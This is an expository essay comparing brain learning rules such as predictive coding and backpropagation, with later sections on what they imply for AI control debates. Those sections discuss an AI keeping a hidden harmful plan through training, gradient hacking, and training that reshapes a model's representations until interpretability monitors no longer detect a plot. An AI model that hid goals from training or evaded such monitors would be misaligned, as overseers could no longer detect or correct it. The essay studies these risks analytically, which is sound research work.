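| 25, then 50 | 142% | 15 | 12 |
| 50, then 25 | 73% | 10 | 18 |
| 25 throughout | 112% | 15 | 12 |
| 50 throughout | 109% | 8 | 11 |

The rising and falling patterns contained the same number of pulses but had opposite effects. Steady stimulation at 50 pulses a second involved the most activity but produced no significant change. A Hebbian rule that responds to total activity would have strengthened synapses the most under steady stimulation.

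The result favours activity-difference learning and fits poorly with predictive coding that uses separate error neurons, because an error neuron that fires steadily should keep changing its synapses. It doesn't refute predictive coding, since nobody knows whether these hippocampal cells would be error neurons, and the theory is mainly about the cortex. Jang and colleagues add that the strongest evidence for error neurons, the weaker response to expected stimuli, could also arise because neurons tire when they receive the same input repeatedly.

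The experiment also can't show whether the synapse needs a change in both the sending and receiving neurons or only in the receiving one, because the two always changed together. The neurons often fired fewer spikes than the researchers had planned, so the synapses may have responded to the voltage rather than the spikes.

Approximate backpropagation and prospective configuration differ on how much feedback would change a neuron's activity in an intact network. Experiments on brain slices can't test this difference because the experimenter controls the neuron's activity. To compare the two theories, researchers would have to record neurons in an animal as a prediction fails, and know how those neurons affect the outcome.

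### Two rules in one neuron

Jang and colleagues tested one group of synapses on each cell. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) followed single synapses in the motor cortex of living mice and found that synapses on different branches of the same neuron learn differently. The mice spent two weeks learning to press a lever for water when they heard a tone (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). One fluorescent sensor detected the chemical signal arriving at a synapse, and another detected the neuron's own activity.

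Synapses on the basal dendrites, which branch out near the cell body, tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as in Hebbian learning. Synapses on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbours, whether or not the neuron fired. When the researchers suppressed the neurons' spikes, the basal synapses strengthened less and the apical ones were unaffected. Most of the strengthening happened in the first days of training, often in neurons that later became more involved in the movement.

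The study shows which synapses strengthen but not how the brain makes sure they are the useful ones, because neither rule, as measured, includes an error or a reward. A teaching signal could still guide the basal synapses by making the neuron fire more at the right moments. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Takaki Komiyama makes in UC San Diego's article *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, where he says the discovery fundamentally changes how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment.

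The finding counts against theories that assume a single rule for the whole neuron, and fits theories that treat the apical dendrite as a separate compartment. It also bears on Kolen and Pollack's solution to the weight transport problem, which requires a forward synapse and its backward counterpart to change by the same amount. If the backward synapse sits on a neuron's apical dendrite, its change has to depend on that neuron's activity, because the forward change does. Wright and colleagues found that apical synapses went on strengthening in neurons that could barely fire. If those synapses carry error signals, this simple version of the solution fails in these cells. Feedback alignment is easier to reconcile with the result, because it doesn't need backward synapses to learn anything in particular.

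It isn't certain that the apical synapses carry errors, and the study covered one cell type in one region. Repeating it with a brain-computer interface would be more informative, because researchers would know which neurons should become more active and could check whether synapses strengthened only on those neurons.

### Working back from activity to the rule

Synapses are hard to observe, so some researchers try to infer the learning rule from changes in neural activity. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) presents a method that relies on a weakness of detailed error signals. To send each neuron its own error, the brain needs an estimate of how that neuron affects the outcome. That estimate becomes outdated if an experimenter suddenly changes how a brain-computer interface translates activity into movement. Learning by trial and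 error from a single reward needs no such estimate, and the changes it produces, though noisy, follow the true gradient on average.

Suppose two neurons control a cursor, and after the change only neuron A moves it, so the true effects are (1, 0). The brain's estimate is still (0.8, 0.6). Learning from neuron-specific errors would change neuron B three quarters as much as neuron A, although B no longer moves the cursor. Learning by trial and error would, on average, change only A. The recorded changes would therefore match the true effects more closely under trial and error, even though it is the cruder method.

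Portes and colleagues tried this on simulated networks that controlled a cursor. They could tell which rule had trained a network by comparing its change in activity with the change each rule predicted. The method assumes that all the learning happens in connections inside the recorded area. It also needs to account for the neurons' noise, since trial and error can only discover directions in which activity happens to vary. Daie found local changes in the motor cortex of mice, which makes the assumption more plausible there but doesn't rule out changes elsewhere.

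*Identifying cortical learning algorithms using brain-machine interfaces* (Pereira da Silva, Alevi and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to published recordings of monkeys that had to adapt when a cursor began to respond differently to their neural activity. About 100 dimensions of activity controlled the cursor's two coordinates, so activity could change in about 98 dimensions without moving the cursor. Learning rules that perform equally well can change activity differently in those dimensions. The paper compared gradient descent, reinforcement learning and a form of feedback alignment, each combined with several strategies, including re-aiming, in which the monkey compensates by intending a different movement.

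The conference abstract reports that the data point to a combination of learning that uses a model of the cursor and learning that doesn't. This fits the idea that the brain uses both detailed errors and coarse rewards. But a mixture can fit almost any data better than a single rule, and part of the change in activity matched none of the candidate rules.

### An experiment to separate settling from backpropagation

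None of these comparisons included prospective configuration, and the behavioural data that Song's group reanalysed can't distinguish it from other theories. Seeing activity shift before synapses change wouldn't distinguish it either, because O'Reilly's theory predicts the same shift. A better test would measure how a neuron's teaching signal depends on the strength of that neuron's effect.

A brain-computer interface would let researchers choose that strength. Suppose several groups of neurons each control their own bar on a screen, and a bar moves g units for each unit of activity. After the mouse has practised with all the bars, the targets move so that every bar falls short by 1. Backpropagation multiplies the shortfall by g. In a predictive coding network that settles first, each group's activity shifts by some amount d, which reduces the shortfall to 1 − g·d. The shift stops when d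 = g(1 − g·d), so

d = g / (1 + g²)

| Strength of effect, g | Teaching signal under backpropagation | Teaching signal after settling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.30 |

Under backpropagation, the neurons with the strongest effect get by far the largest signal. If activity settles first, they get a smaller signal than neurons with a moderate effect, as in Song and colleagues' network with two hidden units. O'Reilly's theory makes the same prediction as backpropagation here, because imposing the outcome changes each group's activity by g times the shortfall.

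We can't answer the question with Francioni's data because every neuron in a group had the same influence on the stripes. The signals were also faint, with a gap of about 0.15 standardised units between the up and down groups, so measuring how the signal changes with g would take many more neurons or sessions. The mice would also have to learn how strongly each group moved its bar, because otherwise no theory predicts a difference.

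If the signals shrank as the effect grew beyond some point, backpropagation would be a hard way to explain them. If they grew in proportion to the effect, prospective configuration could be right only in the form where the outcome has a weak pull, which nearly matches backpropagation.

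## Whether different learning rules produce different learners

Researchers could run the experiment with the bars and find that activity in a mouse's cortex settles before its synapses change. This would matter to a comparison between brains and AI only if settling produced a different learner from the same experience. Two learning rules can differ at every step and still produce networks that behave alike.

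A trained predictive coding network with only its input fixed gives the same outputs as an ordinary network with the same weights, so in layered networks the learning rule matters only through the weights it produces. A rule might also make new kinds of wiring trainable. *Predictive Coding Graphs are a Superset of Feedforward Neural Networks* (van Zwol, 2026) notes that predictive coding can train networks in which every unit connects to every other, although these have so far classified images less accurately than layered ones.

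### The minima that both rules share

Millidge and colleagues proved that a network that settles before learning ends up at weights where the ordinary loss is flat, which is also where backpropagation stops. A minimum, where no small change to the weights improves the loss, is one such place.

The proof splits the energy into the output error, which is the ordinary loss, and the errors of the hidden units. Settling starts from a forward pass, so the hidden errors start at zero. In the river network, as the hidden unit falls from 1 to 2/3, the output part of the energy drops from 0.5 to 0.28 and the hidden part grows from 0 to 0.06. Settling stops there because the effects of the two parts on the hidden unit balance. The weights then change to reduce the loss further, given the settled activity. Neither settling nor the weight change raises the loss, so a network that keeps repeating them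 can stop changing only where the loss is flat.

The proof assumes that weight changes are small, that the network always settles fully, and that the pull of the hidden errors doesn't start out stronger than the pull of the loss. Starting from a forward pass meets the last condition. The first fails in animals whenever a single event changes their synapses a lot, as in the mice whose place cells formed in one lap. A flat place may also be a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

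Millidge and colleagues tested the result on handwritten digits. Settled learning reached about the same accuracy as backpropagation, even though the two rules' weight changes stayed dissimilar throughout training. This is good evidence that different weight changes can lead to equally good solutions, at least on an easy task.

### Which minimum a network reaches

Two learning rules with the same minima can still settle in different ones. The river network has infinitely many perfect settings, because it predicts silence and salmon correctly whenever a = 0 and w·b = 1. Suppose the bear also knows a lake that sounds and smells like the river and drives the same hidden unit through a weight of 1. The bear doesn't visit the lake while it relearns the river, so that weight stays at 1.

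With small steps, backpropagation keeps w² − a² − b² constant, because the changes in the three weights cancel out. The quantity starts at −1, so at the end w² − 1/w² = −1, which gives w = 0.79 and b = 1.27. If the network settles before the weights change, the quantity falls to about −1.09 and the final weights are slightly different.

| How the bear learns | Final w | Final b | Smell expected at the river | Smell expected at the lake |
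|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1.27 |
| Settling first | 0.77 | 1.30 | 1 | 1.30 |
| Changing only a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three bears are right about the river, but they disagree about the lake. In this example, the choice between backpropagation and settling matters much less than whether the early weight changes at all. The starting weights also matter more than that choice. A bear with w = 2, a = b = 0.5 and a weight of 2 from the lake would start with the same predictions, but after learning by backpropagation it would expect a smell of only 1.03 at the lake.

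In a large network, predictive coding and backpropagation may even take the same path. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, studied networks without response curves that have a single output. In these networks the matrix S, which accounts for the difference between the energy left after settling and the ordinary loss, is a single number. If the weights are scaled so that the outputs stay stable as the network grows, this number approaches 1 and the gradients of the two rules converge. In residual networks, where each layer adds a small change to the activity passing through, the relative difference between the gradients shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. The gradients also agreed closely in wide networks with response curves, including a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. These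 runs lasted only 100 training steps, and the deepest models needed up to 100,000 settling steps per training step.

Innocenti and colleagues suggest that the brain is in this regime, since a neuron has 5,000 to 10,000 synapses and the cortex has six layers. Those six are layers of tissue within each area, so they are a poor measure of how many steps a signal goes through. But even with 100 steps and a width of 5,000, the ratio of depth to width would be only 2%. If they are right, settling would give the brain roughly the same gradients as backpropagation using only local signals. Settling would also lose most of the advantages it has in small networks, such as the bear's better memory for the smell of salmon. The paper found that one known advantage, a faster escape from saddles in networks that are deeper than they are wide, becomes unstable as networks grow.

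Accuracy can hide differences in what networks have learned, so Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, compared networks with human brains. They trained one architecture on videos in several ways, then measured how closely its activity matched brain scans of people looking at the same 515 pictures. In one version errors travelled back through every level, while in another no errors passed between levels and each level learned only from its own predictions.

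Both versions resembled the human visual cortex at least about as closely as standard image-recognition networks did. The local version's top-down predictions explained more of the brain activity that bottom-up signals missed than the other version's did, though the two versions also had different objectives. Subtracting the prediction from the input, as classic predictive coding does, had a larger effect and made the match much worse in higher visual areas. Each level of the local version still learned by ordinary gradient descent within that level, so the experiment tests how far errors need to travel, not how synapses would compute them.

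### How brain-like rules perform now

Until recently, brain-like learning rules failed on hard problems, so it was easy to argue that they would produce worse learners. Bartunov and colleagues showed these failures in 2018 for target propagation and feedback alignment, and predictive coding performed worse as networks got deeper.

Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, traced the second failure to errors that faded on their way back from the output. Errors in the early layers were many times smaller than in the late ones, so the early layers hardly learned. Two changes largely fixed this. The first amplifies the error when it first reaches each layer. The second updates the weights by comparing the settled activity with the predictions from the first pass, which the network must therefore store, as it does in the versions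 of predictive coding that match backpropagation.

Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer predictive coding network on the full ImageNet collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They nudged the outputs weakly, once towards the target and once away from it, and used the difference between the two settled states to adjust the network's weights. The correct category was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.2% of new pictures, compared with 12.2% under backpropagation.

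The success is weaker evidence for prospective configuration than it looks, because the gradients match those of backpropagation as the nudge shrinks to zero. In tests on a smaller network, a nudge of 0.0002 was still strong enough. These tests also show that the objective can matter much more than the rule. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, changing the loss from squared error to cross-entropy, which scores the probability a network gives to the right category, cut the error rate from about 71% to 60%. Changing the rule moved it by at most 0.2 percentage points.

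Target propagation has improved as well. The survey *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) attributes the original method's problems to the imperfect inverses its backward connections learned. Difference target propagation corrects for this by passing both a layer's target and its actual activity through the backward connections, then adding only the difference between the results to the activity of the layer below. If the target equals the activity, nothing changes, however bad the inverse is. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), a refined version performs almost as well as backpropagation on small colour photographs and on the shrunken ImageNet.

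O'Shea and Rajendran (2026), in *Closed-form feedback-free learning with forward projection*, introduce a method that sends nothing backwards through the network. Each layer gets targets made by randomly mixing its input with the correct label, and the weights are calculated in one pass through the data. On clothing pictures, DNA sequences and heart recordings, forward projection did better than difference target propagation and standard predictive coding, but not as well as backpropagation.

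The table gives accuracy on new examples. For the full ImageNet, a picture counts as correct if the right category is among the top five guesses.

| Learning rule | Layers | Pictures | Accuracy | With backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding | 10 | Photographs, 10 categories | 72.8% | 92.2% |
| Repaired predictive coding | 10 | Photographs, 10 categories | 92.1% | 92.2% |
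| Standard predictive coding | 15 | Tiny ImageNet, 200 categories | 22.9% | 53.2% |
| Repaired predictive coding | 15 | Tiny ImageNet, 200 categories | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Predictive coding with weak nudges | 10 | Full ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Difference target propagation | Few | Clothing, 10 categories | 79.3% | 88.4% |
| Forward projection | Few | Clothing, 10 categories | 86.3% | 88.4% |

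Depth is no longer a barrier on simple tasks. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers by rescaling their weights. In *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, Seely and Gould (2026) also reached 128 layers and matched backpropagation on pictures of clothing, including in deep, narrow networks where predictive coding fell behind. In their method, each hidden unit keeps a running total of its error, which feeds back into its activity. In the river network, the hidden unit would first fall below 1, and the growing total would then push it back to 1. The total would settle at −1, which equals the error term from backpropagation. Since the activity returns to where it started, the method loses prospective configuration.

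With local learning rules, errors still have to pass through every layer in turn, which causes a delay. Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026) show in *SpatialPC* that this delay depends on how the units are laid out in space. They folded a chain of 65,536 units into a flat sheet and added links between neighbours, so that no unit was more than 258 links from the output. No local rule can do much better on a flat sheet, because the delay must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of units. The cortex is also a folded sheet, though it has long-range fibres as well. The paper's training experiments used at most 256 units and only images of digits and clothing.

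None of this comes close to the scale of a large language model. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* named networks of more than ten layers on data like ImageNet as the main challenge for local rules, with language models further off. Local rules have since partly met the ImageNet challenge. But the methods that get closest to backpropagation on hard problems do so largely by imitating it, so their success is weak evidence of what a substantially different rule would learn at scale.

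### Whether people's small diet of data points to a better rule

Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. If the brain's learning rule caused that difference, the choice of rule would matter a great deal.

In a 2021 online discussion, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed possible explanations for why people need less data than AI systems. Human brains are larger than artificial networks, they bring years of earlier learning to each new task, and they have innate instincts and specialised structures. They might also use a better algorithm than backpropagation. Kokotajlo thought this last explanation was less likely because, he reasoned, brains seem to use predictive coding, which is basically backpropagation.

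A sceptic in the discussion doubted that anyone knew which algorithm the brain runs. Some algorithms need much less data than neural networks but more computation, so the sceptic thought the fact that people need little data could just as well suggest that the brain uses one of them.

They also estimated the size of the gap. Kokotajlo supposed that a person takes in one training example per second, or about a billion in 30 years. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a network's size to the amount of data it should get. Kokotajlo used the scaling laws of the time to estimate that a network the size of a human brain would need about 10,000 times as many examples as a person gets. The sceptic thought people observe and react about ten times a second, which would cut the gap to about 1,000 times.

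Both estimates assume a brain-sized network of about 100 trillion connections, and the answer depends heavily on that size. DeepMind trained its 2022 Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion connections, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 per connection. It found this ratio to be roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The table applies the ratio to a brain-sized network and to one with 0.1 trillion connections, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3.

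| Network assumed | Examples it should get | Gap at one example a second | Gap at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized, Kokotajlo's estimate | 10 trillion | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Brain-sized, Chinchilla's ratio | 2,000 trillion | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| GPT-3-sized, Chinchilla's ratio | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 200 |

We can't infer much about the brain's learning rule from a gap that ranges from 200 to 2 million. Chinchilla's ratio is also meant for deciding how to divide a given amount of computing between a larger network and more data. A child can't choose to get more data, and a larger network generally learns more from each example, so having far more synapses than the ratio would give may be a sensible way to use scarce experience.

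Kokotajlo conceded that other architectures might follow different scaling laws, and that people seek out useful data instead of reading whatever comes. The sceptic later thought that differences in architecture could explain a gap of 1,000, and that human learning might be more or less gradient descent after all. They disagreed mainly about where to start. Kokotajlo hoped to learn from the brain's algorithm how efficient a brain-sized network could be, while the sceptic thought it more natural to measure large networks first and then ask whether the brain fits the same pattern.

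Even if the cortex uses predictive coding, Kokotajlo's argument is uncertain, because only some versions of predictive coding match backpropagation. A gradient-based rule could also be just one part of a more powerful algorithm, as Millidge suspects. But the sceptic's alternative also has a problem, because the brain-like rules that researchers have tested don't reduce the data needed by anything close to a factor of 1,000. In small networks, Song and colleagues' settling method needed only modestly fewer examples than backpropagation.

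The learning rule can matter when examples are very scarce. With 40 or fewer training pictures per category, forward projection beat backpropagation at diagnosing from chest X-rays and retinal scans. With only five retinal scans per category, the network trained by backpropagation scored 87 on its training pictures and 62 on new ones, where 50 is chance. Backpropagation was still better at telling aeroplanes from cars. Networks trained by predictive coding and difference target propagation, which are more brain-like rules, learned nothing useful from so few pictures, so the benefit came from forward projection's particular way of setting targets.

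### Hinton and Gwern

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make backpropagation popular, suggested in 2023 that GPT-4 might instead have "a much better learning algorithm than us." He pointed out that it had at most about a trillion connections, a hundredth as many as a brain, but held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person.

Hinton compares knowledge per connection, while Kokotajlo and the sceptic were arguing about knowledge per example. Backpropagation could be better at storing what it learns from a huge amount of text in few connections, and the brain's rule could be better at learning a lot from little experience. Hinton's figures also don't isolate the effect of the learning rule, since GPT-4 read far more than a person could in a lifetime. Finding out which rule is better would require testing both on the same network with the same data.

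In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), the writer Gwern proposes instead that brains and language models differ mainly in their training regime, meaning the size of the network, the amount of data and the size of the learning steps. Gwern notes that the proposed biological rules perform no better than backpropagation, and that artificial networks learn about as well as people or animals from small amounts of data when the comparison is fair, as when chicks raised in virtual reality are compared with a transformer given similar visual experience.

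A language model is small relative to the amount of text it reads, and training takes it to a solution near its starting point that relies heavily on memorised facts and shortcuts. A brain is enormous relative to the amount it experiences. In Gwern's account, large learning steps keep pushing a network this large for its data out of nearby solutions until it reaches a distant one that captures the underlying pattern. It would make many mistakes along the way and remember few details, as children do.

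In this argument, the learning rule stays the same, and the sizes of the network and its steps determine which minimum the network reaches. Millidge and colleagues' proof covers only small steps.

The main evidence comes from grokking, in which a small network first memorises a set of sums and then, after much more training, suddenly starts to get new ones right. Gwern calls the proposal speculative, and sums are very different from language. Part of the proposal also fits poorly with Innocenti and colleagues' picture of the brain, because Gwern recommends deep, narrow networks, where settling and backpropagation differ most.

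The proposal can be tested with existing methods. Gwern suggests using ordinary backpropagation to train a network of 10 to 100 trillion connections on about 100 million words, roughly the amount a child encounters, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. If the network generalised as well as a person, nobody would need a special learning rule to explain why children need so little data. If it only memorised the words, a better rule would remain a possible explanation, alongside the instincts and specialised structures on Kokotajlo's list.

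## What each account implies for AI training

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, leaving aside deliberate misuse. They argue partly that developers can adjust networks precisely, while parents can only influence children from outside. Some of that contrast would disappear if the cortex learned much as a network does. The rest would remain whatever we discovered about synapses, because it concerns who chooses the learner's objective and experience.

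Pope and Belrose call AI systems white boxes and brains black boxes, because developers can read and change every number inside an AI system. They write that if we could do the same with a brain, we could calculate which synapses to change to get the behaviour we wanted. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes suggests dropping both terms and agreeing on two facts. One is that anyone who has a language model can see all its weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. The other is that if the model reliably answers "apple", it might take decades of work to explain why it didn't answer "banana".

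People need that explanation to check what training has produced, but gradient descent doesn't, because it uses only the slope of the loss for each weight. Nate Soares replied to the essay in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that having the weights is a reason for hope, but that slow progress in understanding them undermines it. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he predicts that whoever understands a model's internals well enough to direct it will also learn how to make it more capable.

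### Whether training would remove a secret plan

Pope and Belrose claim that an AI couldn't keep a plan to kill people hidden through training. They argue that gradient descent would "notice" the plan and make it less likely, because the circuitry behind it could do something more useful. "Notice" is a metaphor for how gradient descent changes a weight if a small change in that weight would change the loss.

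Conjecture, an AI safety company, makes a stronger version of the argument in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*. In gradient hacking, a model would steer its own training to keep a goal that training would otherwise remove. Conjecture argues that gradient descent adjusts everything that contributes to the loss according to its exact effect, so it removes each element of a harmful circuit independently.

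The river network shows how small an exact effect can be. Suppose it has a second hidden unit, k, that also controls something training never measures, such as a plan to raid a campsite. The sight of the river activates k through a weight p = 1, and k feeds into the smell prediction through a weight c = 0.2. The other weights are 1, and this time both the sound and the smell arrive. The bear predicts the sound correctly but expects a smell of 1.2, so the smell error is −0.2. The table shows one update at a learning rate of 0.5.

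| Learning rule | Change in c, the leak | Change in p, which drives the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −0.100 | −0.020 |
| Settling first | −0.063 | −0.013 |
| One shared reward signal | −0.010 | −0.010 |

Backpropagation weakens the leak five times as much as the plan, because p affects the loss only through c. Settling weakens them in almost the same proportion. The shared signal weakens both weights equally, but it also weakens the connection behind the correct sound prediction by the same amount.

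If backpropagation continues in small steps, p² − c² stays at 0.96, so p cannot fall below 0.98. The bear ends up with perfect predictions, a leak of about 0.12, and a slightly weaker connection b that compensates for the leak. With more varied experience, b could no longer compensate and the leak would have to disappear, but p would still be about 0.98. The plan would remain even though it no longer affected the loss.

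A large network could behave differently for two reasons. Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, and p would fade because nothing would push it back up. A large network also has many errors left to correct, so training may repurpose the unit, which is what Pope and Belrose have in mind. This pressure is stronger when capacity is scarce and the plan uses more of it. A plan that is inactive in training doesn't affect the loss, so it gets no correction.

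Sam Marks, who criticized the essay in a comment on Byrnes's post, agrees with part of its argument, that gradient descent makes it harder than evolution does for a system to keep thoughts that don't help it earn reward.

### Why people can keep secret desires

Byrnes offers people as a counterexample. A person can have a secret desire for years and never act on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite the desire while the person thinks millions of other thoughts. He attributes this to the crudeness of temporal-difference learning, which he thinks is mainly responsible for changing desires.

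*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* suggests what this crudeness might look like. It describes an agent that has a model of the world and finds some things in it more desirable than others. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, a separate process updates its desires, perhaps by adjusting the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about at that moment. Under this rule, a desire doesn't change if the agent isn't thinking about it when the surprise occurs. But the process could instead use backpropagation within the part of the agent that scores its thoughts, which would not be crude.

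Temporal-difference learning also doesn't obviously keep an unfulfilled desire from fading. Suppose someone daydreams every evening about leaving their job, and the thought has a value of 0.8. When the daydream ends and nothing has happened, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. If each evening halves the value, ten evenings reduce it to less than 0.001. To explain a desire that lasts for years, Byrnes would need a further assumption, such as that the daydream is rewarding in itself or that the brain learns less from imagined events than from real ones.

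In the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose replies that we have no reason to expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and that it may already be overwriting some. The reward circuitry is only one of many causes of desires. Belrose's point is about the objective, while Byrnes's is about the learning rule, and the two lead to different conclusions if we learn more about the brain.

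If the brain turned out to assign reward errors to its synapses about as accurately as backpropagation would, Byrnes's explanation would be much weaker, because people's secret desires would have survived a precise learning process. The human example would then count against Pope and Belrose, unless Belrose is right that the reward system never penalised those desires. But this defence makes their claim depend on the loss, since an AI's plan could also survive training if the loss never penalised it.

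Prospective configuration has nearly the same implication, because settling also gives each neuron its own error. If the brain instead learns its desires from coarse signals, Byrnes's explanation holds up better, and the fact that people keep secrets is weak evidence about networks. Results from the cortex alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because the cortex could approximate backpropagation when predicting sights and sounds while the striatum and dopamine shape desires by a cruder rule.

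Developers might try to penalise the plan directly by lowering the reward whenever interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity, find signs of a plot. But the gradient also reaches that activity, so training can change how the model represents the plan until the tools no longer detect it.

Byrnes's *In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* describes a brain-like design that avoids this problem. It keeps desires and beliefs in separate parts that learn in different ways. The interpretability tool reads the beliefs, but its output changes only the reward, which trains the desires, so no gradient works directly against the tool. The design could still fail in other ways, since an agent that wanted to avoid detection might learn to steer its thoughts. But here a learner that doesn't send reward errors everywhere has an advantage over one that does. If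 the brain turned out to send reward errors throughout the cortex, it would no longer be an example of such a design, though engineers could still build one.

### Who sets the objective

Pope and Belrose's comparison with parents is better supported. Parents give children role models, rewards and punishments, which Pope and Belrose describe as crude and error-prone. Developers choose the training data and the loss, and they can test the same model repeatedly from the same starting point.

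This difference would remain whatever rule the brain used, because the reward determines where a learned value ends up and the rule determines how quickly it gets there. Suppose a child's reward circuits give 1 for eating sweets and a parent's disapproval takes away 0.3, for a total of 0.7. If the child's estimate moves halfway to the total each time, the value of sweets goes from 0 to 0.35, 0.53 and 0.61, and ends at 0.7. A child whose estimate moved only a twentieth of the way would need more sweets to reach the same value. A developer who wanted a learner to dislike sweets could set the reward to −1, and the value would end at −1 at either speed.

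Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly argues that a learning machine can learn almost anything, and that Byrnes's steering subsystem determines what it has to learn. Parents can't change that subsystem, so they work with an objective that evolution produced.

Byrnes thinks Pope and Belrose give parents too much credit even when children turn out well. In his view, most people become reasonably kind because they have innate drives to fit in and imitate others. Saying that parents shape children into kind adults sounds to him almost like saying that they shape children into adults with four-chambered hearts. Parents can ruin this development through neglect, malnutrition or lead poisoning, but that doesn't mean they produce it. Another commenter, Seth Herd, adds that some sociopaths had a normal upbringing, which suggests that genes make a real difference.

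If Byrnes is right, the contrast between developers and parents is larger but less reassuring. Evolution's contribution to human kindness was a set of innate drives that nobody knows how to write down. Byrnes guesses that the part for compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode. Chatbot developers don't copy those drives. Their reward models learn what adults prefer, so for humour they would learn an adult's taste in jokes instead of the innate circuitry behind laughter. Byrnes accepts that a reward model might capture adult preferences well, but he thinks people should argue for that directly.

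Marks also points to a problem with the data. People may value cooperating with people partly because they grow up among many others of similar ability. By the same reasoning, an AI that spent most of its time with other AIs might come to care about AIs. Developers can choose a model's training environment, so they could try to correct this, but only if they knew which features of a human childhood mattered.

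How much control developers have also depends on what kind of AI they build. A person can lie in bed, think about string theory and work out something important with no new input. Byrnes therefore doubts that choosing an AI's input would give developers much control if the AI could do the same. Belrose replies that developers can also interrupt an AI's reasoning, make it explain itself in human language and return it to an earlier state.

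Byrnes also argues that a brain-like AI would keep learning after its tests, so after reading the morning newspaper it might not be quite the same system that developers had examined. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thinks this is too strong. Sotala argues that if researchers had spent a year watching someone's thoughts and resetting their memory between experiments, most of the researchers' predictions would still hold after that person read one newspaper. Belrose would include the continued learning in the tests.

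Byrnes argues that what an AI learns over years matters more than what it learns in a morning. A company that wanted an AI to deal with rural Florida's zoning laws, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness wouldn't find a ready-made expert, so it would want a capable generalist that could learn on the job. Tests before deployment couldn't cover every job or everything the AI might learn there. This seriously limits developers' control, but the limit arises because the AI learns after deployment, so it would apply equally to an AI that kept learning by backpropagation.

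### Slack and self-reports

Learning rules matter more to the question of what we can infer when an AI describes its own mind. The forum writer orthonormal argues that human learning leaves parts of the mind loosely optimised, while training by backpropagation doesn't. If so, we shouldn't interpret a language model's account of its feelings as we would a person's.

According to orthonormal, a neuron's synapses change only in response to neurons one step away, or at most a few. When the brain makes the same mistake repeatedly, the nearest neurons adjust first, and later mistakes carry the correction further upstream. Rare events that don't seem important never cause these upstream changes, so patterns of thought far from the senses can persist even if they cause occasional errors. Backpropagation, by contrast, sends a correction to every layer each time.

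The size of this effect depends on how often an event happens and how far the correction has to travel. Suppose that each time a mistake occurs, every layer of neurons closes a tenth of the gap between its own correction and the correction in the next layer toward the mistake. The table shows how much of the full correction each layer would have.

| Steps from the mistake | After 10 mistakes | After 100 mistakes |
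|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 7% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 98% |
| 10 | Almost none | 55% |
| 20 | Almost none | 0.2% |

A cortex with only a few levels learns anything that happens a hundred times. Learning could be improved mainly for rare events and for long chains of thought, in which activity goes round the cortex's loops many times.

But predictive coding shows that a synapse can get an accurate error signal from far away even if it receives signals only from its neighbours. If activity settles before synapses change, each neighbour's signal already includes what its own neighbours sent. The amount of slack then depends on how long the network settles. A brain that approximates backpropagation or settles fully would therefore have little of the slack orthonormal describes.

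Another participant in the discussion objected that if corrections barely reach the deeper parts of a human mind, those parts should need more experience than a language model's, yet people seem to need less. Orthonormal replied that people don't learn only from a single pass of input through the brain. Attention can hold an experience in mind and make distant patterns of thought interact, and memory can replay an important event until it has changed the relevant areas. This has some support, since the hippocampus can store an event after one experience and replay it later.

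The objection is also weaker if people's data efficiency comes from the brain's size and training regime rather than its learning rule, as Gwern proposes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*.

The discussion also suggested that slack may be useful. Many methods for continual learning, in which a network keeps learning new things without losing old ones, deliberately restrict each update to a few relevant parts of the network. One participant, speaking from memory, said that the brain seems to do the same and that updating everything at once is basically a bug. The bear that half forgot the smell of salmon when the river went quiet is a small example of that bug. Language models given this kind of continual learning would also acquire some slack, and would then differ less from people.

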